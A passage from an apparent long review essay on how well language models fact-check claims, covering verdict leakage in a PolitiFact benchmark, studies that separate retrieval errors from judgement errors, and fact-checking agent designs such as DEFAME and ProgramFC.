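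DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than by how they reason. Stanford, the lead author's university, repeats that conclusion in its summary, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The results support the conclusion only if the models still had to reason about the information in the summaries they were given.

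### The summaries contained the answer

The summaries left little to reason about. Each ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries in the prompt included one of the matching article. The model's task was therefore to find the summary about the claim and copy its rating. Deleting the bracketed verdict would not have fixed this, because GPT-3.5 had seen the verdict when writing the summaries and had been told to focus on the article's main conclusion. Lu and Setiawan point out that MultiFC had the same fault.

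The pattern of scores also looks like copying. When GPT-4o had six summaries, its average precision over the six ratings was 0.97 and its average recall was 0.85, so when it gave a rating, it nearly always gave PolitiFact's. Two newsrooms checking the same claim agree much less often. Most of the lost recall must come from claims on which GPT-4o answered "Not enough information". With search and summaries, its F1 was 0.97 on "Half true" and 0.96 on "Mostly false", the labels on which human fact-checkers agree least, but 0.78 on "Pants on fire". This suggests copying even more strongly, because a model that was weighing evidence would probably do worst in the middle of the scale.

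The condition is still a reasonable test of a useful product. False claims recur, and a service that recognised an old one and reported the published verdict would save time. In the study, a search that needs little computation worked well over an archive of 24,451 summaries. It would probably work less well in practice, because the queries used PolitiFact's own wording of each claim and a reader's wording would be messier. Small models can fail even at this task. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.38 despite being given the answer for nearly every claim.

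### Search and the original articles

The search results have the same problem to a lesser degree. PolitiFact's articles are on the open web, and DeVerna and colleagues counted how often the models linked to the article about the claim being checked. GPT-4o linked to it in 46% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 44%. When the prompt also included summaries, the figures were 59% and 45%.

A rough calculation indicates how much of the gain copying could explain. Suppose GPT-4o copied the rating whenever it linked the article, and on all other claims did only as well as it had from memory. Its accuracy would be

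0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.27 = 0.61.

Its actual accuracy with search was 0.77, up from 0.27, so copying from linked articles could account for about two-thirds of the gain. For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation gives 0.59 and the actual accuracy was 0.61, so copying could account for nearly all of the gain.

To reach 77% overall, GPT-4o must have been right on at least 57% of the claims for which it did not link the PolitiFact article, about twice its accuracy from memory. Some of that gain may come from checking primary sources. But 36% of its answers had no links, and it could have read the PolitiFact article without citing it. The sites that both GPT models cited most were fact-checkers, including FactCheck.org and Snopes, which may have checked the same claims.

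A link is also weak evidence that a model read the linked page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compared seven configurations of newer models on identical search results, and they answered without opening any page between 2.6% and 76% of the time, depending on the configuration. For a PolitiFact claim, the few lines shown in the search results might be enough to answer from if they include the rating.

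DeVerna and colleagues also found that nearly 99% of the citations they could score went to sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers generally credible. The cited sites leaned left on a scale from −1, for sites that only Democrats share, to +1, for sites that only Republicans share. The most common score was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own, but the lean remained when they left PolitiFact out. In their introduction, they call this a strong liberal bias. That overstates the result, because the scale is based on who shared links to a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and a site can have a mostly Democratic audience without slanting its reports. They are more careful in their discussion, where they leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search engines or the sources available.

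### Facts without the verdict

Testing whether reasoning is a limit would require giving the models the facts that PolitiFact gathered without its conclusions. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, did this with other models. Three paid annotators spent 20 to 25 minutes on each of 3,000 PolitiFact articles, deleting every sentence that gave away the verdict or added the fact-checker's interpretation. In an article about a photograph that supposedly showed a crash in Indiana, they kept the fact that a photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier, and deleted the remark that the picture "doesn't show it". They dropped 18 articles that no longer contained enough information to decide the claim. The other 2,982 were spread evenly over five ratings, with "Pants on fire" merged into "False", so random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.20.

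| Model | Full article | Article without verdict cues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4, question by question | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question by question | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The first three models answered in a single step, and without the cues two of them did no better than guessing. The last two worked in steps. Each wrote a question about the claim, answered it from the article, repeated this until it had no more questions, and then chose a rating. Without the cues, this worked better than answering in a single step, but 0.38 is still far below 0.90.

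People did well with the same stripped articles. On a sample of 200, the three annotators' ratings and PolitiFact's agreed with a kappa of 0.71. Some annotators may have remembered a verdict if they had also edited the articles. Even so, the articles apparently contained enough facts for a careful reader to get close to PolitiFact's rating. The models could not do this, so access to the right information was not their main limit.

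Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.26 in one run and 0.22 in another when it had to answer its own questions from memory, without any article. The two runs should have matched because neither used the articles, so differences of about 0.04 may be noise. The facts alone raised the score to 0.38, and the fact-checker's commentary raised it to 0.45. Both gains were much smaller than GPT-4o's gain of 0.64 when its prompt contained the verdict.

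All five models were small or from 2024, and small changes in the wording of the prompt moved some of their scores by as much as ten points. GPT-4o or o1 might have done far better on the stripped articles. No one seems to have published a run of that test with either of them, or with any model from 2026. We would learn more from such a run than from another round of searches.

It would also test reasoning modes more fairly. DeVerna and colleagues report that reasoning added 0.06 on average, but that average covers only the three models that improved. Including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which lost 0.03, lowers it to 0.04. The results also vary a lot, with o1 scoring 0.12 more than GPT-4o and o3-mini only 0.01 more. More importantly, the reasoning models worked either from memory alone, where reasoning cannot supply a missing statistic, or with the verdict in the prompt, where there was nothing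 left to work out. Either condition is a poor test of whether a model that reasons at length is better at weighing evidence.

### Is a six-point scale a fair test?

PolitiFact's ratings depend partly on judgement. According to *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, from the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL, the reporter suggests a rating, three editors discuss it, and two votes decide. They also consider how PolitiFact has handled similar statements. A model that has never seen those precedents has to guess where the editors draw the line between "Half true" and "Mostly false".

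Other fact-checkers can rate the same claim differently. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the American site Snopes had checked, and found identical ratings for 69.6% of them. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly false" because lawmakers' pay had not changed but their office budgets had gone up. Of the 228 differences, 98 came from the rating systems themselves, 59 from a difference of focus like this one, 57 from claims that were not quite the same, 13 from timing, and only one from a real conflict.

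PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* agree less. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements between "Half true" and "Mostly false". An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put the agreement at a kappa of 0.52. Poynter (2017) reported that PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, objected that Lim had matched the two scales too rigidly, because one "Pinocchio" on the *Post*'s scale could correspond to "Mostly true" or to "Half true". Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the two newsrooms' ratings of statements Donald Trump made as president. They found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and nearly complete agreement on whether it was false, although the *Post*'s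 database held only statements it had judged false or misleading.

The score therefore mixes two abilities, telling true from false and placing a claim on a particular newsroom's scale. A model that always correctly placed a claim in the top three or bottom three ratings, but chose among those three at random, would be right on a third of the 6,137 claims, with a macro F1 of about 0.33. Nearly all the models scored lower than that from memory, so they did not sort the claims perfectly, but a model that scores 0.3 may still have some ability to tell true from false. The 2023 result of 72% on true and false is a better measure of that ability in ChatGPT at the time, though a tool that is wrong on more than a quarter of claims is still a poor fact-checker.

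The prompt left out the date of the claim, which made the test harder than it had to be. PolitiFact bases its rulings on what was known when the speaker made the statement. In one claim from the study, Mike Pence said that American abortion law "today" was closer to China's and North Korea's than to western Europe's. The answer may depend on whether he said it before or after June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A model that found the PolitiFact article would get the date along with the verdict.

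"Not enough information" could never be a correct answer, because PolitiFact has no such rating. Its editors once considered adding "Unsubstantiated" but decided against it, fearing they would use it for very many claims, Nieman Lab reported. When Senator Harry Reid made a claim about Mitt Romney's taxes that nobody could confirm or rule out, PolitiFact rated it "Pants on fire" because he had produced no evidence. A cautious model would have answered "Not enough information" on that claim and been marked wrong.

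### Newer models

DeVerna and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in July 2026, when all 15 models were already old. The weak results for Gemini are the most outdated. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, which suggests that it hardly used the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave web sources in 99.4% of its answers in *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual test on other claims. Search still improves accuracy. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, it raised every configuration's accuracy on claims by 27 to 42 points.

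No one appears to have repeated the six-point test on models from 2026. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) merged the ratings into three classes and got an F1 of 91% from Llama 3.3, a model from December 2024, on a sample of 508 claims. The claims came from a collection published in 2020, so the model's training data could have included the verdicts.

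The closest test of a 2026 model is in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), where GPT-5.4 mini scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were. The average score rose from 0.66 for "True" claims to 0.76 for "Mostly true", 0.87 for "Mostly false" and 0.92 for "False", so it followed PolitiFact's order but was high even for true claims. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.86 after seeing these averages. With that cut-off, the model caught 92% of the false and mostly false claims but recognised only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. Its macro F1 was 0.70, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly better. Only 201 of the claims were true or mostly true, so calling every claim misleading would have been 91% accurate, compared with the roughly 89% implied by GPT-5.4 mini's results.

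## Tracing errors to finding evidence or to judging it

DeVerna and colleagues attributed most of the errors of commercial models to missing information, but the models that Shukla and colleagues tested did badly even with PolitiFact's facts in the prompt. Final scores cannot separate these two causes, because a wrong verdict is scored the same whether the system missed a document or misread it. In a November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded which passages a system had at each stage of a check and compared them with the reference evidence to see where each error began.

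### How the study works

Their system searches a collection for passages that might bear on a claim, and a controller decides whether to search again and for what. A selection step then keeps up to eight passages of at most 2,400 characters each. A language model acting as judge reads the claim and these passages, rates each one as supporting or refuting the claim, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. If the judge's reply does not support its verdict, validation rules can change the verdict to "not enough evidence". The main experiment used one model for all these decisions, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight Alibaba model that is small by late-2026 standards.

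The system checked each of the 293 claims under two conditions. The claims came from FEVER (100), AVeriTeC (100) and FEVER 2.0 (93), a set that people wrote to cause errors in fact-checking systems.

In the first, it searched small stores that held only annotated evidence. The FEVER store had 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 store had 52. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of the questions and answers that annotators had written for it. Almost any search succeeds in a store this small, so the remaining errors must mostly come from later stages.

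In the second condition, the system searched the full collections, which contain 20.8 million two-sentence passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from 72,768 archived web documents.

A claim counted as having complete evidence if the judge's passages included everything in at least one set that the annotators marked as sufficient. For the Acme claim, that means all three passages linking the company to Mira, Mira to Alder and Alder to France. Of the 293 claims, 228 have annotated evidence. The other 65 are Wikipedia claims whose correct verdict is "not enough evidence".

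### The search controllers

The usual search in the study was a hybrid one. It ranked passages once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, then gave each passage the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two rankings, counted from zero. Suppose the passage "Alder is a city in France" comes 36th by shared words and does not appear in the other ranking at all. It scores 1/95 = 0.011. A passage about some other founder born in France that comes sixth in both rankings scores 2/65 = 0.031. A second model then compares the best candidates with the claim and reorders them, which does not help Alder much because its passage barely resembles the claim.

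The controllers differ in what they do about a gap like this:

- The single pass searches for the text of the claim and stops.
- The adaptive gate shows the passages to the model and asks whether they are enough and, if not, which fact is missing. If the model has read that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, it can search for the country that Alder is in.
- The question ledger has the model write up to three questions before it searches for anything. It could ask who founded Acme and where the founder was born, but the first search for the birthplace has to do without Mira's name. The model then marks which questions the passages answer and can follow up on the others.
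- The dependency controller puts the questions in order and inserts each answer into the next search. The program checks that the name "Mira" really comes from a passage before it searches for where Mira was born.
- The tool agent, described earlier, chooses every action itself.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with hybrid search, or for the agent with whatever searches it chose.

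| Controller | FEVER, small store | FEVER 2.0, small store | AVeriTeC, small stores | FEVER, full | FEVER 2.0, full | AVeriTeC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Adaptive gate | 81.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 | – | – | – |
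| Tool agent | 80.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

In the small stores, the single pass gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that have any. The other controllers used about two to nine times as many model calls but brought no consistent improvement, because there was almost nothing left to find. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate sent the judge the same request as the single pass.

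The dependency controller works most like a person checking the Acme claim, but it did much worse than the others. If any plan, answer or quotation was in an invalid format, the scoring counted the whole claim as wrong, even though the judge still returned a verdict. The controller also had to pass an extra validation rule. The result mainly shows that a 9-billion-parameter model is unreliable at producing many correctly formatted outputs in a row. Many of the claims, especially those from FEVER, can also be checked with a single sentence of evidence, so planning in steps could help little.

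### Errors with complete evidence

The single pass got 78 claims wrong in the small stores. The judge had complete evidence for 56 of them. These were 33 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims with complete evidence, 15 of 62 for FEVER 2.0 and 8 of 65 for FEVER. This error rate is highest on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, although annotators had already condensed the evidence into short answers.

The most common error was abstaining unnecessarily. The system answered "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that were supported or refuted, although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a decisive verdict, but the validation rules overturned it.

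One of the 18 is a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the prosperity of the country. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. One of the rules requires a decisive verdict to have at least one passage that the judge rated the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage supported the claim, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough evidence".

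This case would count as a success on a measure of search quality and as a failure on an accuracy score, which would not show the cause. The negative wording may have confused the model, since "supported" would be the correct verdict on the claim that Labor Day does honour workers. Five of the 18 cases follow this pattern, although only two of the five claims contain a negation. In all five, the judge's ratings of the passages pointed to the correct verdict. A program that derived the verdict from those ratings would have been right each time, but this program could only abstain.

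Another rule, triggered by reporting words such as "said" or "declared", did more damage. It made the model check whether the passages established who had said what and when, and the program withheld ten verdicts as a result, seven of them correct. The affected claims included "35% of revenue goes to states", where the program mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would get. But over all 293 claims, the net loss was only five correct verdicts, and a developer who noticed these faults could repair most of them.

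The rule that requires a matching passage can also reject correct verdicts that combine evidence. In two cases, two passages together supported a claim, and the judge correctly answered "supported" and marked each passage as partial support. The rule rejected the verdict because neither passage supported the claim alone. The Acme claim would probably fail in the same way.

The 15 abstentions by the judge itself show more about how the model reads. The judge did not treat a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. When the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, the judge answered that the passages did not address the event. In one case, it did not divide two numbers in the evidence to check a percentage. Some of these answers are defensible. For example, a film can be both science fiction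 and horror, and the annotators drew a conclusion that the judge did not. Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort the 15 cases into types, and no person checked the sorting independently.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in an earlier test with supplied evidence. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification*, separated rumours that can be judged strictly from the evidence from those that need an inference to the most plausible explanation. One rumour of the second kind claimed that there was a second suspect in the 2014 Sydney café siege, while the evidence mentioned only one man throughout. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 got 25 of 27 rumours of the first kind right but only 3 of 7 of the second. With seven worked examples in the prompt, it got 22 of 27 and 6 of 7. Seven rumours are far too few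 for a firm conclusion, but fact-checkers often have to draw inferences of this sort.

### Larger judges did not abstain less

Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten open-weight models from eight families, and all ten abstained on some claims that were supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 did so least often, on 17 of 215 claims, while the larger 122-billion-parameter version did so on 28 and the most cautious model on 82. The contradiction between ratings and verdict also appeared in eight of the ten models. In this part of the study, the researchers did not check whether the passages contained complete evidence.

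Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by giving the judges the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got 186 right and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model got 156. The larger models abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

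The researchers also tried a procedure in which two model calls proposed quotations for and against the claim, another call assessed each quotation, and the program derived the verdict. It abstained on almost half of the claims, so it got only 153 to 164 right. It worked better as a correction to the judges, improving every one by 3 to 10 points when its decisive verdicts replaced theirs.

### Searching millions of passages

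With the full collections, the single pass's accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. For the Wikipedia claims, failure to find the evidence does not explain most of the drop. The single pass still found complete evidence for 54 of the 66 FEVER claims that have any, and it got 56 of these 66 right, compared with 57 in the small store. On FEVER 2.0, it got 45 of 62 right, compared with 44 in the small store.

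Nearly all of the loss came from claims that should be labelled "not enough evidence". The system recognised 49 of these 65 claims when it searched the small stores, but only 14 when it searched 20.8 million passages. For 39 of them, the small store contained nothing about the subject, which made abstaining easy. The larger store nearly always contains something about the subject, and the judge then gave a decisive verdict. Some of these verdicts may be right if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators overlooked, but nobody has checked this.

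On AVeriTeC, the system's losses were mostly on refuted claims, where it got 20 of 66 right instead of 42. For 60 of the 99 claims whose evidence cites a web page, at least one cited page is missing from the archived collection. A perfect search could have found every cited page for the other 39 claims. The single pass got 26 of these right in the small stores and 13 in the full collections, and it retrieved every cited page for only six of them. Poor search explains part of this fall, but the judge also had to read raw web text instead of an annotator's tidy answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

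No controller recovered the loss. The question ledger now sent the judge different passages for about four claims in five, but it made nearly as many verdicts wrong as it corrected. The tool agent used eight to eleven calls per claim and found complete evidence for 48 FEVER claims, but it passed complete evidence to the judge for only 43, fewer than the single pass. On average, it seems to have searched longer without selecting better evidence.

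### Different verdicts on identical requests

Most differences between the controllers are too small to interpret, partly because the judge sometimes answered the same request differently. This happened even though Pavlíček and colleagues had fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. In principle, these settings should produce identical replies to identical requests.

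The researchers repeated the single pass on the small stores with 293 identical requests, and 20 verdicts changed, 11 of them between right and wrong. On the full collections, 32 verdicts changed across 292 identical requests. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6% with no change to the system, while the total number of correct verdicts was almost the same (151 and 152). The researchers suspect that the server's reuse of stored computations contributed, but they did not test this. In other repeats, including one with 714 claims, the two runs agreed exactly.

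On AVeriTeC, the agent scored 6 points higher than the single pass, repairing 13 verdicts and damaging 7, but 100 claims are too few to show that this gain is real. If the agent made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The evidence for a gain was stronger for the adaptive gate when the researchers reran the full collections without reloading the model between calls. It repaired seven verdicts and damaged one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The gain is at best one to four points, with more than twice as many calls.

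The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have raised or lowered the scores. So they ran the single pass and the agent on 714 fresh Wikipedia claims. The single pass got 55.7% right and the agent 54.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the agent being 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better. The agent is therefore unlikely to help much on Wikipedia claims, at least with a model of this size. A larger model might plan its searches much better.

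One easy way to use the variation is to ask the model several times and take the majority verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did this in the companion study with the same passages in five different orders, which raised the number of claims the 9-billion-parameter model judged correctly from 186 to 196.

### Retrieved and reference evidence in other tests

Other researchers have found that verdicts are usually much more accurate when based on reference evidence than on retrieved passages. Usmanova and colleagues found that reference evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 by 14 to 22 points on their four benchmarks, and concluded that search is the main bottleneck.

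A small experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 seems to strengthen the case further. The table shows the model's accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the macro F1 of language models on biomedical claims from *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026).

| Claims | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, 63 claims | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| ClimateCheck, 55 claims | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |
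| Biomedical claims (macro F1) | 33.1% | 34.3% | 64.8% |

When the model read the retrieved passages, its correct verdicts on AVeriTeC fell from 51 to 24, so at least 27 correct answers became wrong. A version that could request a second search reached 47.6% accuracy, but on ClimateCheck the second search lowered accuracy slightly.

Usmanova and colleagues argue that the difference cannot come from the model's reasoning because the model was the same throughout. This holds for the difference between the two kinds of evidence, but it does not explain why a model that knew the answer abandoned it after reading a few poor passages. If the prompt resembled the one they used for Llama, it asked how the evidence relates to the claim, and "not enough evidence" would be a sensible answer to irrelevant passages. The 38.1% may therefore partly measure how closely the model followed its instructions.

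Reference evidence also makes reading look easier than it is. AVeriTeC's annotators worked from a finished fact-check, so their answers already pick out the relevant facts and sometimes combine them. A model that does well with these answers might still do badly with the pages they came from.

Choosing the right source is a separate difficulty. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on Japanese claims taken from chatbots' answers. The spread between the models tripled when they had to select a source from a set of pages instead of reading a given passage. A page on the right subject can still mislead if it covers a different version or period. In *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), an agent checked whether pictures agree with facts about the world. On items that need specialised knowledge, it searched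 for the right thing 84.2% of the time, but the evidence it chose matched the right item, version and period only 25.9% of the time.

Giving a system more text sometimes hardly helps. *Peerify* (2026) tests how well systems judge whether a paper supports the claims that reviewers make about it. Even with the full context, the best system judged only 44.2% of the claims correctly in the part of the benchmark where the evidence is scattered and the reviewer's meaning needs some interpretation.

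### Evidence in an awkward place

The position of the evidence in the prompt can also change the verdict. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on claims that were either supported or refuted. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers placed the reference evidence at eleven points in a filler text, Wikipedia's article on the llama, and varied the total length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words).

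Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the very beginning or end of the text, and it tended to fall as the text grew longer. On FEVEROUS, a set of Wikipedia claims, Qwen3-8B got 81% right with the evidence alone and 61% with no evidence. It got 53% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through a 4,096-token text, while Qwen3-32B got 73% in that position. The filler text was unrelated to the claims, whereas a real search returns nearly relevant text, which may be more distracting.

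On HOVER's multi-article claims, the five models got between 61% and 65% right when given all the reference evidence and no filler, only 1 to 10 points better than with no evidence. On FEVEROUS, the evidence added 14 to 20 points. Better search could not have improved the HOVER scores much, because the models already had the evidence they needed and could not combine it.

### False evidence

Real evidence is often incomplete or wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) uses 190 claims in each of four languages, along with the matching fact-checking articles. Shah had GPT-4o-mini remove the sentences that gave away the verdict, then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and altering details in the sentences most similar to the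 claim. The damage affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

The altered details did by far the most harm. With English articles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the lower level and 16.8% at the higher one. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the lower level reduced its score only to 55.8%.

No claim in the test is true, and 181 of the 190 English ones are refuted, so accuracy is nearly the same as the share of claims the model labeled "refuted". Always answering "refuted" would score 95%. If someone rewrites an article so that it no longer contradicts the claim, a model that reads it correctly will stop answering "refuted". The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model relied on its evidence, and it had little alternative with only one article. A newsroom that requires two independent sources might notice the conflict. An automated system would also need a second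 source, and would have to determine which of the two was wrong.

Language affected scores even when the articles were undamaged. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Machine translation into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%, so much of what looked like poor judgement was probably poor understanding of Greek and Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B did better than Llama in both languages but worse in English.

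Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely too little on the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that fact-checking models often gave the same verdict after the supporting evidence was removed. In the companion study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judges and the procedure with several roles still gave decisive verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims when only unrelated passages remained. If such a verdict is correct, it raises the accuracy score even though the model did not get it from the evidence.

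### How much lies in search and how much in judgement

The errors of the single pass in the main study divide as follows.

| What happened | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Reference evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Search found it, but it was not among the judge's passages | 2 | 3 |
| Judge had complete evidence, verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
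| Wikipedia claim that should get "not enough evidence" | 16 | 51 |
| System failed on a claim with evidence | 4 | 2 |
| No cited page to trace | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | 78 | 142 |

In the full collections, 68 of the 142 errors (48%) occurred when some of the reference evidence was missing. Missing evidence probably caused at most that share of the errors, because a system can often reach the right verdict without the annotators' exact page. For example, the single pass correctly judged 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a missing page. Better searching or selection could have supplied the missing evidence in only 31 of the 68 cases, because the collection did not hold all the reference evidence in the other 37.

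Another way to divide the errors is to see how many remain when search is nearly perfect. The system got 52% of the 293 claims right with the full collections and 73% with the small stores, where the evidence was already condensed and easy to find. The small stores therefore removed a little under half of the errors, though part of that improvement came from the empty stores, which made abstaining easy. For a small model, then, judgement accounts for at least as many errors as search. A newsroom that bought a better search engine for such a system would still get about one verdict in four wrong.

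The balance looks different for a stronger model. Most of Claude Opus 4.8's errors would disappear with better evidence: it was wrong on 39 of 63 AVeriTeC claims when it read the retrieved passages, but on 8 with reference evidence, and some of those 8 may be faults in the labels. However, the search in that test was crude, and the model could answer most of the claims from memory. The most direct evidence on combining facts is still the HOVER result, which comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Finding out whether a 2026 model still struggles to combine facts would require the same test on claims too new for it to remember.

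## Whether models can plan an investigation

Pavlíček and colleagues built a tool agent that could choose every search itself, but its extra steps brought no clear gain. However, it ran on a small model and had little guidance on how to investigate. Other researchers have tried better agent loops, professional guidelines, training and stronger models.

### How DEFAME plans

Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe the agent that several of these studies start from. It keeps a written report on the claim, which the model rereads at every stage:

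1. Plan: the model proposes a few actions, such as a web search or a reverse image search. The program keeps a list of past actions so that the model does not repeat them.
2. Run: the program carries out the actions and collects up to three web pages for each. It leaves out major fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim.
3. Summarise: the model adds the useful findings to the report and drops the rest.
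4. Discuss: the model works through the claim step by step and marks what is still missing.
5. Judge: the model picks a verdict. If it picks "not enough evidence", the agent returns to planning, for up to three rounds in all.
6. Justify: the model writes a short explanation with links.

One test claim said that a picture showed the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after being shot. The shooting happened in May 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and GPT-4o without tools called the claim false for lack of evidence. DEFAME, using the same model, ran a reverse image search and a web search and found the picture in articles from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera. Its location tool wrongly suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave this little weight compared with the news reports. It judged the claim supported, which ended the loop.

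The agent searches further only when the model reports too little evidence, so a hasty "supported" or "refuted" is not rechecked. Braun and colleagues examined 20 of DEFAME's errors on VERITE, a set of pictures with captions, and found that hasty verdicts were the most common cause. The model often answered "supported" as soon as it found any picture that fitted the caption, even if it was not the picture in the claim. A quarter of the errors came from failing to find enough evidence in three rounds of searching, mainly because the evidence was in a video or on a site that the program could not read. In three cases the benchmark's label was wrong.

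Another error came from a summary that left out a critical detail. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks statements in research reports, describes a remedy in which an agent searches broadly, summarises what it finds, and then queries each document with detailed questions to recover what the summary omitted.

Braun and colleagues also tested how much the planning contributes. The table shows F1 on MOCHEG, a set of claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, and accuracy at telling true from false on VERITE.

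| Version of DEFAME | MOCHEG | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| One round only | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| Every tool used once, with no planning | 58.7 | 83.0 |

Letting the model go back for more evidence added 12 points on MOCHEG, where the claims are mostly text. Letting it choose its tools added only about one point on either dataset, although it made the checks cheaper. Models apparently benefit mainly from being able to search again after reading something, as fact-checkers routinely do.

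### Writing the whole plan first

ProgramFC (Pan et al., 2023) writes its complete plan as a program before it looks anything up. Its later searches can still use earlier answers, and on four-step claims this improved retrieval of the needed paragraphs by 37% over a single search.

The plan also made up for a model's weakness. With a program to follow, an 80-million-parameter model did about as well on four-step claims as an 11-billion-parameter model that answered in one step.

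But the program can't change once it is running. Pan and colleagues had people examine 300 wrong verdicts, 100 for each length of claim. For two-step claims, 71% of the programs were correct and the error came from running them. For four-step claims, only 23% were correct, and 57% had the wrong structure. One claim said that Emery, a ghost town, was near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up a city near Emery and checked whether that city, instead of Emery itself, was near the one by the turnpike. No later step could correct the mistake.

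Planning is also easier than usual with HOVER's claims, because their wording makes the steps nearly explicit. Pan and colleagues contrast them with "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". To check that, one has to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and the claim mentions neither date. The 2021 OpenAI model that wrote their programs struggled with such claims. Many political claims are similar, since a statement that emissions have fallen doesn't specify which years to compare.

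DEFAME plans only its next few actions and can recover from a poor start. But nobody can inspect its plan in advance, whereas a reader could have spotted the Emery mistake before the program ran.

### AFP's guidelines as instructions

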